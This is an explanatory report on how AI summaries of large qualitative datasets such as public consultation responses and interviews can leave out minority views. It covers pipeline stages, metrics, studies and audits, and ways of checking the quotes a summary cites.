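# Checking AI summaries of large qualitative datasets for what they leave out

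## The task: approving a summary of more text than anyone will read

Qualitative data is evidence in people's own words, such as interviews, free-text survey comments and submissions to a public consultation. Analysts often use thematic analysis to make sense of it. They attach short labels (codes) to passages and group related codes into themes, which are broader patterns of meaning. The list of codes or themes, with definitions, is the codebook. They then use the codebook to sort every response and see how often each theme comes up.

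Language models now do much of the work of summarizing large qualitative datasets. *Position* (Yi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 56 studies from the previous three years that used them for thematic analysis. The models produce a synthesis, a short account of the themes in a large body of text, often with a few supporting quotes linked to each claim. An official, researcher or manager then has to approve it, usually after reading only a small fraction of the material.

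Reading all the text in a large qualitative dataset is rarely realistic. The UK Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports that the department's tool has processed 200,000 consultation responses, more than 8 million words. Staff who checked the tool's themes against a sample of responses needed one to five hours per hundred. At that pace, checking all 200,000 would take 2,000 to 10,000 hours. Canada's government used language models on the responses to its AI strategy consultation, and MHCLG's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) describes a pilot by the UK's housing and local government ministry. Companies work at this scale too. In one week of December 2025, the AI company Anthropic had a version of its model Claude interview 80,508 people in 159 countries. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from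 AI*, Claude also sorted the answers into categories and picked out representative quotes.

### An invented example: the bus consultation

In this invented example, a council wants to replace its fixed bus routes with on-demand buses, which passengers book by smartphone. It asks the public and gets 5,000 responses, of which 2,600 support the plan, 1,500 oppose it and 900 do neither.

An AI system produces a report with 10 themes and 40 claims. Each claim cites three responses and no response is cited twice, so the report links to 120 responses. The other 4,880 are the uncited remainder. One sentence in the report reads "Respondents welcomed the proposal".

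Among the 5,000 are 100 people (2%) who cannot book because they have no smartphone. The report never mentions this, and no claim cites any of the 100. The system did process their responses, and it put them here:

| Where the system put the response | All responses | People without a smartphone |
|---|---|---|
| At least one theme | 4,400 | 25, under a broader theme |
| "No reason given" | 450 | 60 |
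| "Other" | 150 | 15 |
| Total | 5,000 | 100 |

### From responses to report

ThemeFinder is a convenient system to examine because anyone can read its code. The Incubator for AI, a UK government software team, developed it, and the government's Consult tool uses it to find themes. The team's *ThemeFinder* page lists the main stages: generate themes from batches of responses, condense them, refine the wording, optionally cut the list to a target number, then map responses to the final themes. Other systems differ in detail but mostly follow the same order.

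The model gets the text in pieces because it can take in only so much at once, a limit called the context window. Salgado, Kendall and colleagues (2026) warn in *LLMs in Qualitative Research* that a model may ignore the earlier part of an input that exceeds the limit, and that people using a chat window may not notice. When Lambeth council in London pasted consultation responses into a chatbot, some responses were missing from the analysis and the themes were inconsistent between queries, according to LOTI's *Consultation thematic analysis using large language models*. The council therefore built a tool that processes the responses in batches. Small datasets can also need batching. *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations* (2026) describes a study with 31 participants whose transcripts were processed in four batches to avoid a drop in quality.

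Long interviews also need to be split into pieces. Jeldtoft and Yousef (2026), in *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis*, settled on two question-and-answer pairs per piece. Shorter pieces risk losing context, while longer ones make the model more likely to overlook part of the text.

Some responses are removed before the model processes them. *Who Writes the Codebook?* (Tamme, Hantel and Schepers, 2026) started with 1,542 interview records and kept 668, partly by requiring at least 30 words from the respondent. That filter is sensible for interviews, and the paper reports the counts. In the bus consultation, the same filter would remove the response of anyone who wrote only "I don't have a smartphone".

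Some software records the text lost at this stage, and some doesn't. A chat window that drops text keeps no record of it. Batch software can count what goes in and what comes out, but it may not keep the count at every step. In the code shown in the Incubator for AI's *API reference*, ThemeFinder's main function returns a list of responses that failed during sorting but discards the list of those that failed during theme generation. A batch of 50 responses could fail during theme generation and the output would look normal. The system would still sort those responses later, into themes generated without them.

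The next step is to generate candidate themes, which ThemeFinder does by sending the model 50 responses at a time with a request for the common themes. Shuffling the bus consultation responses into batches of that size would give 100 batches, with an average of one person without a smartphone in each. Only about 8 batches would contain three or more such people. A request for common themes does little to prompt the model to list something that one person in fifty brought up. Some prompts are stricter, such as one in *How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?* (2026) for the "top 9 most prevalent themes", which excludes the tenth however much it matters.

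Other systems build the codebook from a sample. Tamme and colleagues gave each of their eight models the same 15 interviews per topic. A random sample of 15 has about a 74% chance of missing a view that 2% of people hold. Human analysts have the same problem to a smaller degree. The Department for Transport's guidance suggests building a codebook from 100 to 200 responses, and a random sample of 100 still has about a 13% chance of missing such a view.

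A view that drops out during generation leaves no record, because it never became a theme. To make this less likely, the Department for Transport's tool runs several model "analysts" over the same responses, reshuffled for each one. It also looks separately for rare themes of high policy relevance, which the department calls "golden insights".

This produces far too many themes, many of them duplicates, so the system merges them into a codebook. According to its documentation, ThemeFinder's condensing function has "no artificial target" for the number of themes, but the code keeps condensing until the list has 30 or fewer themes or stops shrinking. An optional clustering function has a target of 10 themes and by default returns only the "significant" ones, with a threshold of 10%, so a 2% view is unlikely to be returned unless it is merged with others.

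Merging can also hide a view inside a theme where nobody would look for it. On the same 291 interview segments, Jeldtoft and Yousef's system produced 10 themes and a human analyst produced 19. This compared a small model (Mistral 7B) with a single human, so the exact ratio means little. One of the system's themes, "Struggles in Education", included the code "limited access to child healthcare". Someone who reviewed only the theme titles would not have known that child healthcare came up.

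Designers can make the condensing step keep a very good record of its changes. Ornelas, Araújo and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Thematic Analysis*, have the model fill in a table with each original code, its replacement and the reason for the change. The Department for Transport's tool gives users a comment explaining each merger. ThemeFinder's main function returns the final themes without the candidates, but a team can save every list by running the stages one by one.

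Once the codebook is fixed, often after a human review, the model goes back through the responses and labels them. ThemeFinder labels 20 responses at a time and allows several themes per response. The Department for Transport's tool uses several models and keeps a label only when most of them assign it. Anthropic allowed several labels for each person's concerns but only one category for their main wish for AI, so that count leaves out any second wish.

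This step loses responses that don't fit the codebook. They can land in a leftover category like "other", go under the nearest broad theme, or get no label. Tamme and colleagues had eight models code 13,166 passages. Using their own codebooks, the models left between a quarter and two fifths of the passages blank, although each codebook included a code for relevant content that fitted nowhere else. Many interview turns probably need no code, but no human checked the blanks. The blanks are also ambiguous, because the software recorded passages that a model had skipped in the same way as passages it had judged irrelevant.

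Sorting still leaves the most complete record of any step, typically one row per response, but a row can be wrong. In the bus example, 60 people gave a good reason and the system filed them under "no reason given". Yi and colleagues recommend that analysts report the share of passages assigned to at least one theme. Counted by response rather than by passage, the bus figure would be 88%, which looks good but doesn't show who is in the other 12%.

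The last step is writing the report. In the Department for Transport's process, people write it and choose the quotes, while in more automated systems the model drafts the claims and attaches the quotes. A theme in the codebook can have hundreds of responses and still get no claim, and a claim can lose the qualification that made it accurate. The links don't help readers catch either problem, because they run from claims to responses, and the 4,880 uncited responses have no links to follow back.

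### Names for the errors

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim-level provenance | Links from each claim to the passages said to support it | "Respondents welcomed the proposal", with links to three supportive responses |
| Omission | Something in the data that bears on the question asked and is absent from the synthesis | No mention of people who cannot book |
| Minority theme | A view held by a small share of respondents, whatever their demographic group | The 2% without a smartphone, who may be of any age or income |
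| Selective emphasis | More or less prominence for a view than the data and the stated purpose warrant | Nine paragraphs on supporters' reasons and one on those of the 1,500 opponents |
| Overgeneralisation | Wording that extends a finding to more people, places or cases than the data support | "Respondents welcomed the proposal", when 52% of them did |

"Residents welcomed the proposal" would be even worse, because people choose whether to answer a consultation. As the Department for Transport points out, the share of responses that mention a theme is therefore not the share of the public that holds the view.

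Evaluators score these systems with three numbers. Precision is the share of what the system reported that is right, and recall is the share of what it should have reported that it did report. F1 combines them into one figure, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) gives an example in which a reviewer assigns themes A and C to a response and the system assigns only A. Precision is 1 because the one theme the system assigned is correct. Recall is 0.5 because the system found one of the two themes, and F1 is about 0.67.

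The same measures apply to whole lists of themes. In the Department for Transport's blind test, where human analysts and the tool worked separately, the tool found 124 of the 165 human themes, a recall of 0.75. Its precision was 0.50, so half of its themes matched nothing on the human lists. The humans may have missed those themes or thought them unimportant, or the tool may have made them up. The department did not distinguish between these explanations.

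Recall measures omissions, but it has two weaknesses. It only compares the summary with a reference list, so it doesn't count a view that the human analysts also missed. It also gives every theme the same weight. Suppose a careful analyst of the bus responses would have listed the report's 10 themes plus the smartphone problem, which means some people can no longer catch a bus. The report would still score a precision of 1, a recall of 0.91 and an F1 of 0.95.

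A theme missing from the list also causes errors in the sorting, because every response that should carry that theme counts as a miss. The department's report cites a 2024 experiment by Francis and colleagues in which models sorted responses into model-written themes. The researchers compared the result with human sorting into human-written themes, and the best F1 was 0.45.

### When leaving something out matters

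Every synthesis leaves something out. The Incubator for AI accepts that theme generation is necessarily a "condensation exercise". The person approving a synthesis should object to omissions only if knowing about them would lead a reader to a different conclusion.

Suppose 80 people each complain about a different stop where the present bus runs late, and the report summarises them all as "current services are unreliable". This is compression, because the planner loses the names of the stops but keeps the point. The smartphone problem is different. A planner who has only the report might approve a service that takes bookings by app alone, while one who knew about the 100 people would add a telephone line or reconsider the whole plan.

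The Department for Transport notes that a more common theme is not necessarily more influential in a policy decision. However, one of the Incubator for AI's checks compares theme rankings and excludes themes that appear in fewer than 5% of responses, on the grounds that they matter less to the overall picture. The cut-off has a reasonable technical basis, since changing a few labels can shift a rare theme's rank substantially, but it also means that a theme found in 2% of responses could disappear without affecting the result.

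Whether an omission matters also depends on the purpose of the exercise. If the council had asked only what colour to paint the buses, leaving out the same 100 people would be harmless. A merger that looks like compression can also become an omission if its label leaves out an important detail. Suppose the 25 people under the broader theme were grouped under the heading "booking is difficult". A planner who saw that might well pay for a better app, which wouldn't help someone who has no phone to run it on.

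## What AI summaries of many voices leave out

The bus consultation is invented, so it can't show how often real summaries lose a view like the one about smartphones. Researchers have measured this mainly by asking people whether a summary reflects what they think, or by computing how similar each response is to the summary. By both measures, summaries represent unusual views less well than common ones. The gap is fairly small in the largest comparison of models, and some of the more alarming figures elsewhere result from the way the measure works.

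### Asking people whether a summary reflects their view

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, built a dataset called DeliberationBank. They collected 3,000 opinions by putting each of ten questions to 300 Americans. Five questions asked for a position on a policy, such as whether the government should provide basic health insurance, and five were open-ended, such as how AI had changed the respondent's life. Five language models then wrote 750 summaries from samples of these opinions.

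A separate group of 4,500 people judged the summaries. Each person first wrote an opinion on the question, then rated a summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The relevant one here is representativeness, or how far the summary reflected the rater's own perspective. The others were informativeness, neutrality and whether the rater would approve of policymakers using it.

This design is sensible because people are well placed to judge whether a summary covers their own opinions. But the models' input did not include the raters' opinions, so a low rating could mean either that the model dropped a view or that nobody in its sample had expressed it.

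To get around this and cover many more summaries, the researchers trained a small model, DeliberationJudge, on 3,600 of the human judgments to predict how someone with a given opinion would rate a given summary. They then had 18 language models summarise the original opinions and used DeliberationJudge to score each summary against every opinion that had gone into it.

The drawback is that DeliberationJudge predicts people's ratings instead of collecting them. On judgments held back from training, its representativeness scores had a correlation of about 0.5 with human scores. Across the four qualities, the best general-purpose language model reached a correlation of about 0.2, compared with 0.48 for DeliberationJudge. But a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation in people's ratings. An average over thousands of opinions is more trustworthy than any single score, provided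 that the judge doesn't underrate unusual opinions in particular.

Zhu and colleagues defined "minority" in two ways. First, for two of the questions, they collected 1,000 new opinions each, asked respondents whether their view differed from that of most people in the US, and counted those who said yes as a minority. Second, they used software to convert each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and to group the responses by stance or topic. Within each group, the software picked out the responses with the fewest close neighbours, about a tenth of the total.

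Minority opinions scored lower on representativeness under both definitions:

| Definition of a minority opinion | Gap on US tariffs | Gap on how AI changed your life |
|---|---|---|
| The respondent thinks most people disagree | Up to 0.08 | About 0.02 |
| The software flags the response as an outlier | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Groups of the same size chosen at random differed by only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size doesn't explain the gap. The average gap for outliers across all ten questions was 0.036, and every model's was between 0.031 and 0.040.

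The effect is consistent, but it is modest on the original five-point rating scale. The researchers rescaled a range of −1 to 7 to scores from 0 to 1, so one point on the original scale equals 0.125. A gap of 0.08 is therefore about two thirds of a point, and a gap of 0.036 is a little under a third.

It's also unclear whether these two definitions pick out the minority opinions a summary should include. Fewer than one in ten of the opinions flagged by either definition were flagged by both. One respondent who claimed a minority view was unsure about tariffs and wanted more data, which is a common position. One outlier used AI to help brew kombucha, which a summary for policymakers can safely leave out.

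Neither definition matches a minority theme. The software would probably miss the bus passengers without smartphones, because it compares each response with its 20 nearest neighbours, and 100 people with the same complaint have plenty of close neighbours. DeliberationBank is good evidence that summaries represent odd or isolated opinions slightly less well, but it's weaker evidence about a complaint that 2% of people share.

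The paper's abstract also names bias from input order as a risk, but the paper's own test found no consistent pattern. The researchers gave GPT-5-mini and a Qwen3 model 500 or 1,000 opinions at once and checked whether representativeness rose or fell with an opinion's place in the list. Text that exceeds the context window is a separate problem.

### The audit of Canada's AI consultation

Summaries written for an experiment aren't edited by officials, as summaries of a real public consultation can be. In October 2025, the federal department Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) consulted the public on a national AI strategy. According to the law professor Michael Geist, in *An Illusion of Consensus*, the department received 64,600 responses to 26 questions. It used models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to read them and identify common themes.

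The raw responses are public, so outsiders can compare them with the official report. *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) does this for two topics. After cleaning, there were 2,496 responses on education and skills and 2,757 on safe AI and public trust. These 5,253 responses came from 2,861 people, most of whom answered on both topics. The official summary of each topic was six sentences long.

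Mahajan turned every response and every summary sentence into an embedding, then gave each response a coverage score:

c(i) = max_j cos(e_i, s_j)

Here e_i is the embedding of response i and s_j is the embedding of summary sentence j. Their cosine measures how closely they point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1. The formula compares each response with all six sentences and keeps the best match. A response therefore scores well if just one sentence is close to it, even if the response makes three separate points.

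A response counted as "excluded" if its score was more than one standard deviation below the average for its topic. By this measure, 16.9% of the education responses and 15.3% of the trust responses were excluded. Mahajan also grouped the responses by meaning, into nine clusters for education and seven for trust, and exclusion rates varied widely between clusters. The rate was 78.6% in a cluster critical of educational technology and 88.1% in one that expressed distrust of oversight, while some other clusters had almost no excluded responses.

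In the April 2026 preprint, both official summaries did worse than chance. Mahajan drew six whole responses at random, treated them as the six sentences of a summary, and repeated this 2,000 times. The official summaries' average coverage was 9.1% lower than the random sets' for education and 8.0% lower for trust.

A later version reverses this result. According to its abstract, the official summaries had *higher* average coverage than random text of exactly the same length. Whether the difference was statistically significant depended on the embedding model. The abstract is reproduced on The Living Library, a website that collects governance research. The later result is the one to use, so "worse than random" is worth removing from any briefing that includes it.

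The change of baseline matters because longer text covers more. Respondents could answer up to three sub-questions per topic, and Mahajan joined the answers together, so six whole responses could easily run much longer than six sentences. Length can have a strong effect on coverage. *The Summary Loop* (2021) scored news summaries by how well a model could use them to fill in words blanked out of the article. Summaries averaging 45 words let the model fill 73% of the blanks correctly, against 48% for nine-word headlines. People wrote those summaries, so a tight word limit reduces coverage for human writers too.

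Another result in the revised audit is probably more useful to someone writing a summary. Mahajan compared the official text with extracts of the same length, selected using one part of the responses and tested on another. The extracts had better average coverage and did better for the worst-covered responses, so the six-sentence limit can't fully explain the low scores. But unlike an extract, a government summary has to read as a coherent account.

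### Problems with the measures

The exclusion rates of 16.9% and 15.3% are almost useless for judging the quality of the summaries, because about 16% of values in any bell-shaped distribution lie more than one standard deviation below the average. If ISED had published a far better summary that raised everyone's score by the same amount, the exclusion rate would have stayed the same.

Mahajan's own checks with other cut-offs also show that the figure of one in six respondents excluded follows almost entirely from how exclusion is defined. For education, a cut-off half a standard deviation below the average excludes 31.8% of responses, and a cut-off two standard deviations below excludes 1.6%. On a normal curve, about 31% and 2% of responses would fall below those cut-offs.

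The cluster figures don't have this problem. If low scores had been spread evenly, about 16% of each cluster would have fallen below the line, far less than 79% or 88%. The clusters ranked in the same order at every cut-off, and the same clusters were at a disadvantage with two other embedding models.

Scores for individual people are much less reliable. The other embedding models agreed with the main one on 86% to 91% of responses, but most responses are not excluded under any of the models, and this raises the agreement rate. If two models each flag 16% of responses and agree on 86% overall, nearly half of the responses flagged by one are not flagged by the other. Mahajan's accompanying software can generate pages where participants check whether a summary represented their submission. This is a bad use of the score, because it can help an analyst find a group of responses worth reading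 but can't establish that the government left out a particular citizen.

The preprint also compared key phrases, using software to extract 30 from each summary and about 2,270 from the responses to each topic. Between 77% and 83% of the summary's phrases also appeared in the responses, but only 13% to 18% of the responses' phrases appeared in the summary. Mahajan argues that a fair process would have produced roughly equal figures, and that the difference indicates selective extraction.

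Comparing 30 summary phrases with 2,270 phrases from the responses must give low recall, whoever chose the 30, so low recall doesn't show that the official summary was selective. If each summary phrase could match only one phrase from the responses, the maximum recall would be 1.3%. The reported figures are as high as they are only because one summary phrase could match many. Testing for selectiveness would require comparing the official summary with a different summary of the same length.

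A deeper weakness of the coverage score is that embeddings capture a text's topic better than its stance. Suppose the bus report contained the sentence "Respondents found it easy to book by smartphone". The response "I can't book because I have no smartphone" would probably be similar enough to count as covered, even though it describes the opposite experience.

The score can also understate how well a summary covers a response. In Mahajan's example, a respondent writes that AI will destroy the teaching profession, and the summary mentions "concerns about job displacement". The summary covers the point in more general words, but the score would be only moderate. Mahajan therefore treats a low score as a reason to investigate, not as proof of exclusion.

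One of the six official sentences on trust mentioned strong scepticism and strict regulation, yet 88% of the cluster that distrusted oversight fell below the line. These people may have doubted that any government could oversee AI, in which case a call for strict regulation misses their point. Or the sentence may have covered their views reasonably well, but in language the embedding model rated as distant from theirs. Someone has to read the responses to find out which explanation is right.

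Automatic coverage scores still have some value. In *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*, Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025) tested several of them on 370 summaries of political articles, each built to include a known set of key points. BERTScore, which also relies on embeddings, had a correlation of 0.53 with true coverage, while a language model's ratings from 1 to 5 had a correlation of 0.71. But BERTScore picked the better of two summaries 82% of the time, compared with 74% for the language model. The source articles had only about five passages each, so summaries of thousands of responses could well be harder to score.

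The Canadian audit also can't separate what the models dropped from what officials cut, because it compares the first input with the final output. BetaKit's *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start* quotes the department as saying that human reviewers "validated and refined" the AI analyses. Text from the AI system then went into the report, partly paraphrased and partly word for word. The preprint attributes the omissions to a "structural property of neural summarization", but it had no summary written by people alone for comparison.

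Geist's reading of the same government report gives some reason to doubt that the models were the main cause. ISED had also appointed a 28-person expert group, published its 32 papers and used AI to summarise them. Geist found that the official summary smoothed over real disagreements, such as whether to regulate quickly or hold back for fear of slowing deployment. Geist had used ChatGPT and Perplexity to summarise the papers, asking them to list the main themes and areas of disagreement. If off-the-shelf models find the disagreements when asked for them, the instructions or the editing may have done more than the models to make the official summary blander. This is one informal comparison, but anyone can repeat it with the published papers.

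### Losses within one person's story

A model can also drop a view while condensing a single long interview, before any comparison between people. Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Whose Story Gets Told?*, using 154 life-story interviews from a long-running American study of adulthood. Participants, 57% of them white and 43% Black, had described their lives as chapters in a book, averaging about 3,500 words. Three small open models summarised each account and listed the person's core values. The data was too sensitive to send to the larger commercial models.

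In the study's cleanest test, the researchers gave the models the same interviews and changed only whether the instructions stated the person's race and gender, so any consistent difference had to come from the model. When the instructions included those details, all three models listed personal growth or self-awareness less often for Black men. One model listed hard work more often for white men and less often for white women.

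The researchers also compared the wording of summaries and interviews, without telling the models who was speaking. The pattern here was less consistent. One model's summaries stayed closer in meaning to the original for white men's stories than for Black men's and women's. Another's were closer for white men than for white women, and the third's were least close for Black men. These differences could come partly from how well the similarity measure handles different ways of speaking.

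Three psychology students then read eight of the interviews in full and judged the summaries. They repeatedly noted that the models left out or played down serious events. Summaries of one interview consistently omitted a brother's death, and another woman's detailed account of being molested as a child did not appear at all. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that safety training may have made the models avoid the subject, but they didn't test this.

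Omissions can also make the rest of a summary misleading. In another case, a man described early success at school and then a slide into addiction connected with his family. In the summary, his whole life had revolved around addiction. A team studying what leads people into addiction would lose the part of his account it needed. If the team built its themes from summaries like this one, checking the themes later would not recover what was lost.

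The study doesn't give a rate for such omissions. The researchers had asked the students to rate comprehensiveness and significant omissions, but dropped those questions because the students had wrongly assumed that the summaries covered the entire interviews rather than just the life-chapters section. They removed the written comments affected by the misunderstanding and still found the complaint about serious events to be common. They also state that many of the differences between groups are small and that some of the models may be good enough to use in practice. With eight interviews and three small models, the examples are a better guide to what a reviewer should look for than to how often omissions occur.

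### Why views go missing

Rarity is the obvious cause, and Zhu and colleagues think the gap is larger for tariffs because minority opinions on that topic are scarce. Average summary quality in their study rose as the number of opinions went from 10 to about 100 and then stayed level up to 300, which suggests that volume isn't the problem, at least up to that number.

Larger models tended to write better summaries overall, but the gap for outliers was similar across all 18 models. All of them date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

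Writing style also seems to matter, though its effect is hard to separate from the way researchers measure coverage. In the Canadian data, the shortest fifth of responses scored about 0.04 lower on coverage than the rest after adjustment for other features of the text. Responses with forceful words such as "must" and "essential" scored about 0.02 higher. Summaries may favour people who write at length in the style of a policy document, or a very short text may give the embedding less to match.

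Mahajan found that a response's distance from the centre of its cluster was the strongest predictor of low coverage. This finding is partly circular because the same embeddings determine both the distance and the coverage score.

Hesitant language is a less convincing explanation. Zhu and colleagues suggest, based on a few examples, that people who feel they are in a minority express themselves less confidently, which makes models more likely to overlook them. But Mahajan counted words such as "perhaps" and "might" and found that responses with more of them had slightly higher coverage.

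Whatever the cause, people who fall below the line on one subject seem more likely to fall below it on another. Of the 2,392 people who answered on both Canadian topics, 154 were below the line on both, compared with about 54 expected if the two were unrelated. This could reflect a stable writing style or a stable opinion, since someone who distrusts AI in schools may well distrust it elsewhere.

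Some views are removed before an audit measures what a summary leaves out. Mahajan's audit excluded responses in French and responses of fewer than five words before calculating any scores. It would therefore have excluded "No AI in schools", which is four words long.

The way models label passages is another likely cause of omissions. *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations* found that model-written codes tend to paraphrase, and sometimes capture the most prominent words in a remark but miss its meaning. Agreement with human analysts was weaker for abstract themes such as power dynamics, which the model scattered across several categories. If a passenger writes "I love the idea of the new buses, they sound wonderful, but I haven't got a smartphone", a code based on the most prominent words would record enthusiasm for the new buses and leave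 out the lack of a smartphone.

A summary can count supporters and opponents correctly and still leave out some of their reasons. *When Models Disagree (2026)* compared several models on public comments and found that they identified support or opposition correctly in about 93% to 96% of cases, however the prompt was worded. The themes they produced varied much more, and the choice of model appeared to matter more than the prompt. A team could therefore report the right percentages for and against a plan, while its list of reasons depended heavily on which model it used.

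### Showing the model what it missed

Software that measures the gaps can also send its findings back to the model for another attempt. In *Improving LLM Thematic Analysis through Metric-Driven Self-Correction*, Im and Park (2026) tried this on 90 product reviews in three categories. After the model generated themes, their system measured how far the themes fell short of covering the reviews, how unequally they covered subgroups, and how well their ranking matched the data. It then gave the model the results as a structured critique.

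With Gemini 2.5 Flash, three rounds of this feedback cut the average coverage gap from 80.4% to 18.6%. But the model overcorrected, making the ranking of themes less accurate and widening the differences between subgroups. In the bus consultation, a revised report might now mention smartphones but make them seem like the public's main concern, or include one neglected group's views while others fell further behind. Gemini 3.1 Pro did not overcorrect, so a stronger model may handle the feedback better.

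Part of the improvement comes from the test's design, because the system gave the model its score and then measured the same score again. A better test would be whether people who had read or written the reviews found the new themes more complete. The test also covered only 90 product reviews, while the consultation received 64,600 responses.

Another approach is to have the model write several drafts and keep the best one. Ri and colleagues had a small Llama model write nine summaries of each set of articles, then used a second model to choose the one with the best coverage and accuracy. This worked better than having the model critique and revise its own draft, which brought only marginal gains. Those critiques contained no measurements, which may be why Im and Park's critiques helped more. Choosing among drafts can't recover a view that all of them leave out.

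### Whether people would do better

This evidence doesn't establish that human analysts should write the summaries. Zhu and colleagues compared 18 models with one another, not with human-written summaries. The Canadian audit compared the official text with random text and extracts. Subbiah and colleagues printed one human-written summary as an illustration but didn't score people and models side by side.

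When researchers do compare people with models, they usually treat the human version as correct. The Department for Transport's blind test did this, and the study of model-written codes also measured how closely the model matched human analysis. Neither design can show that a person missed something a model found.

A fair test would have analysts and models summarize the same responses within the same word limit, then ask the respondents whether each summary reflected their view, without telling them who wrote it. Zhu and colleagues already have the questions and rating method for this, but they would need to add summaries written by people and show the summaries to the original respondents.

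## Checking the citations: what it catches and what it cannot

When a report links its claims to quotes, it is worth following the links, because models sometimes invent quotes or misuse real ones. But a reviewer can follow every link and correct every false claim without learning anything about the views the report leaves out.

### How to check a citation

For each claim, open the responses it links to and ask four questions:

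1. Does the quote exist in the original data?
2. Does it come from the person or group the report attributes it to?
3. Does it support the claim when you read the whole response?
4. Is the evidence broad enough for the claim's wording?

The easiest check is whether a quote appears in the data. Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues (2025), in *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence*, searched the data for each quote in full, then for runs of three consecutive words and for key words. They called a quote fabricated only if they found nothing similar. This check works only if the model was supposed to quote exactly. In *Attitudes and Willingness to Participate in Drug Clinical Trials*, a study of cancer patients, the first prompt allowed paraphrases, which made the quotes hard to verify, so the researchers rewrote it to require verbatim quotes.

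Software can do most of the searching. Bakharia, Shibani and colleagues, in *From Transcripts to Themes*, used fuzzy matching, which tolerates small differences such as a missing comma. A person should still look at whatever the software flags. *Research in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes a check that flagged 17 quotes, of which 14 were verbatim. The software had flagged those 14 because of formatting, such as the doubled quotation marks in some data files. The model had altered the other three, but only by tidying a stray space and smoothing a phrase.

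In an attribution error, the words are real but credited to the wrong source, as when a bus operator's comment is presented as a passenger's. In interviews and focus groups, a model may quote the researcher as if they were a participant. Three links may not lead to three different people, so this is worth checking too.

Checking the context means reading the whole response. Suppose the report quotes only "I love the idea of the new buses" from the passenger who goes on to mention having no smartphone. The quote is genuine, but it would be misleading as evidence that this person is happy with the plan.

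The last question catches overgeneralisation. If a summary says "Respondents welcomed the proposal" and links to three supportive responses, those responses show only that some respondents did, so the reviewer should either narrow the wording or ask for a count.

A citation often supports a claim only partially. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) grades support as full, partial or none, separately from whether the system cited the right document and passage. A reviewer can use the same grades to decide which claims to reword and which to cut.

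Judging whether a source supports a claim is also the hardest part to automate. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested eight models as citation checkers. The best F1 score was 0.91 for judging relevance but only 0.75 for judging support. The test was deliberately difficult, with only 18% of the citations supporting their claims, so models may do better on an ordinary report. Even so, a person should check the claims that could change the decision.

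### How accurate model-extracted quotes are

The share of quotes that the model invents ranges from most to almost none in published studies, and seems to depend a lot on how people use the model. Jowsey and colleagues reported the worst figures. In September 2024 they uploaded five health research datasets to Microsoft Copilot, one at a time, with a single prompt asking for a complete thematic analysis. On average, 58% of Copilot's quotes were fabricated and 36% were correct, but the results varied widely between datasets.

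The published human analyses of the same data also contained errors. On average, 79% of their quotes were correct and 15% counted as fabricated. Some of the quotes counted as fabricated may be real, because one team had released only 15 of its 54 interviews.

De Paoli (2025), in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, reanalysed one of the five datasets, on which Copilot had fabricated seven of its eight quotes and got none exactly right. GPT-4o coded one interview at a time, with separate prompts for codes and themes. It extracted 273 quotes, and De Paoli matched 20 of them to quotes that the original researchers had published. The model, the prompts and the amount of text per request all differed between the two analyses, so we can't tell which of them made the difference.

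Bakharia and colleagues also processed transcripts one at a time and got much better results than Copilot's. About 8% of the quotes from GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were not verbatim. The differences were minor, such as punctuation or a dropped "like", and the researchers found no outright inventions.

*What can we learn from running qualitative analysis 129 times* reports less favourable results from a series of workshops held in 2025. Participants ran the same prompt repeatedly on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-20b. All four models produced plausible themes but also made serious errors, including fabricated and misattributed quotes.

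*What happens when you run the same AI qualitative research synthesis prompt* reports that 31 researchers in the first workshop used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, and all of them found misquoted or fabricated data. One bad quote per run would be enough to produce this result, so it doesn't mean that most quotes were wrong.

Workshop participants felt that validating the output properly was "more work" than doing the analysis from scratch. This is plausible for a set of interviews small enough for a researcher to read in full. It's much less likely for 5,000 consultation responses, where checking 120 citations takes a small fraction of the time needed to read every response.

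The most recent figures are better. *Large language models for thematic analysis in healthcare research* (Hill, Dahil and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 test of ChatGPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and QualiGPT, a ChatGPT-based tool, on the transcript of a two-hour focus group. The tools had to support each code with a verbatim quote and its segment number. Only 1.2% of the quotes were missing from the transcript or failed to support their code, though the error rate was considerably higher when the researchers also counted partial matches and quotes from the facilitators. A single 12,000-word transcript is also an easier test than a large consultation. Newer models may do better, but searching the data will show whether the quotes in a particular report are real.

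A genuine quote can still be a poor choice. Wen, Clough and Paton (2025), in *Leveraging large language models for thematic analysis*, asked GPT-4o to find the relevant excerpts in ten evaluation reports from the charity Tearfund, where a human coder had marked 162. Most of the model's excerpts were not ones the coder had chosen (precision 0.41), and it missed nearly half of those the coder did choose (recall 0.53). These figures measure how closely the model's selection matched the coder's, not whether it fabricated quotes, and they treat one person's choices as correct.

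Tearfund's expert complained that the models had coded too many irrelevant excerpts, but added that "they have not missed or overlooked many". The expert may have been thinking of a third set of reports, for which nobody had measured recall. Still, someone could easily get this impression with a recall of 0.53, because the output includes the irrelevant excerpts but not the missed ones.

Hill and colleagues' results also show that models can quote accurately and still have low recall. In a separate task, they gave the models a list of ten codes to apply to the same transcript. The models assigned only 30% of the labels that an expert panel had assigned. Two human analysts averaged 34%, so low recall isn't unique to models.

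### Why sound links can't rule out an omission

The links in a report go from claims to responses, so a reviewer can follow them to test precision. Testing recall requires knowing what else should be in the report, which the links don't show.

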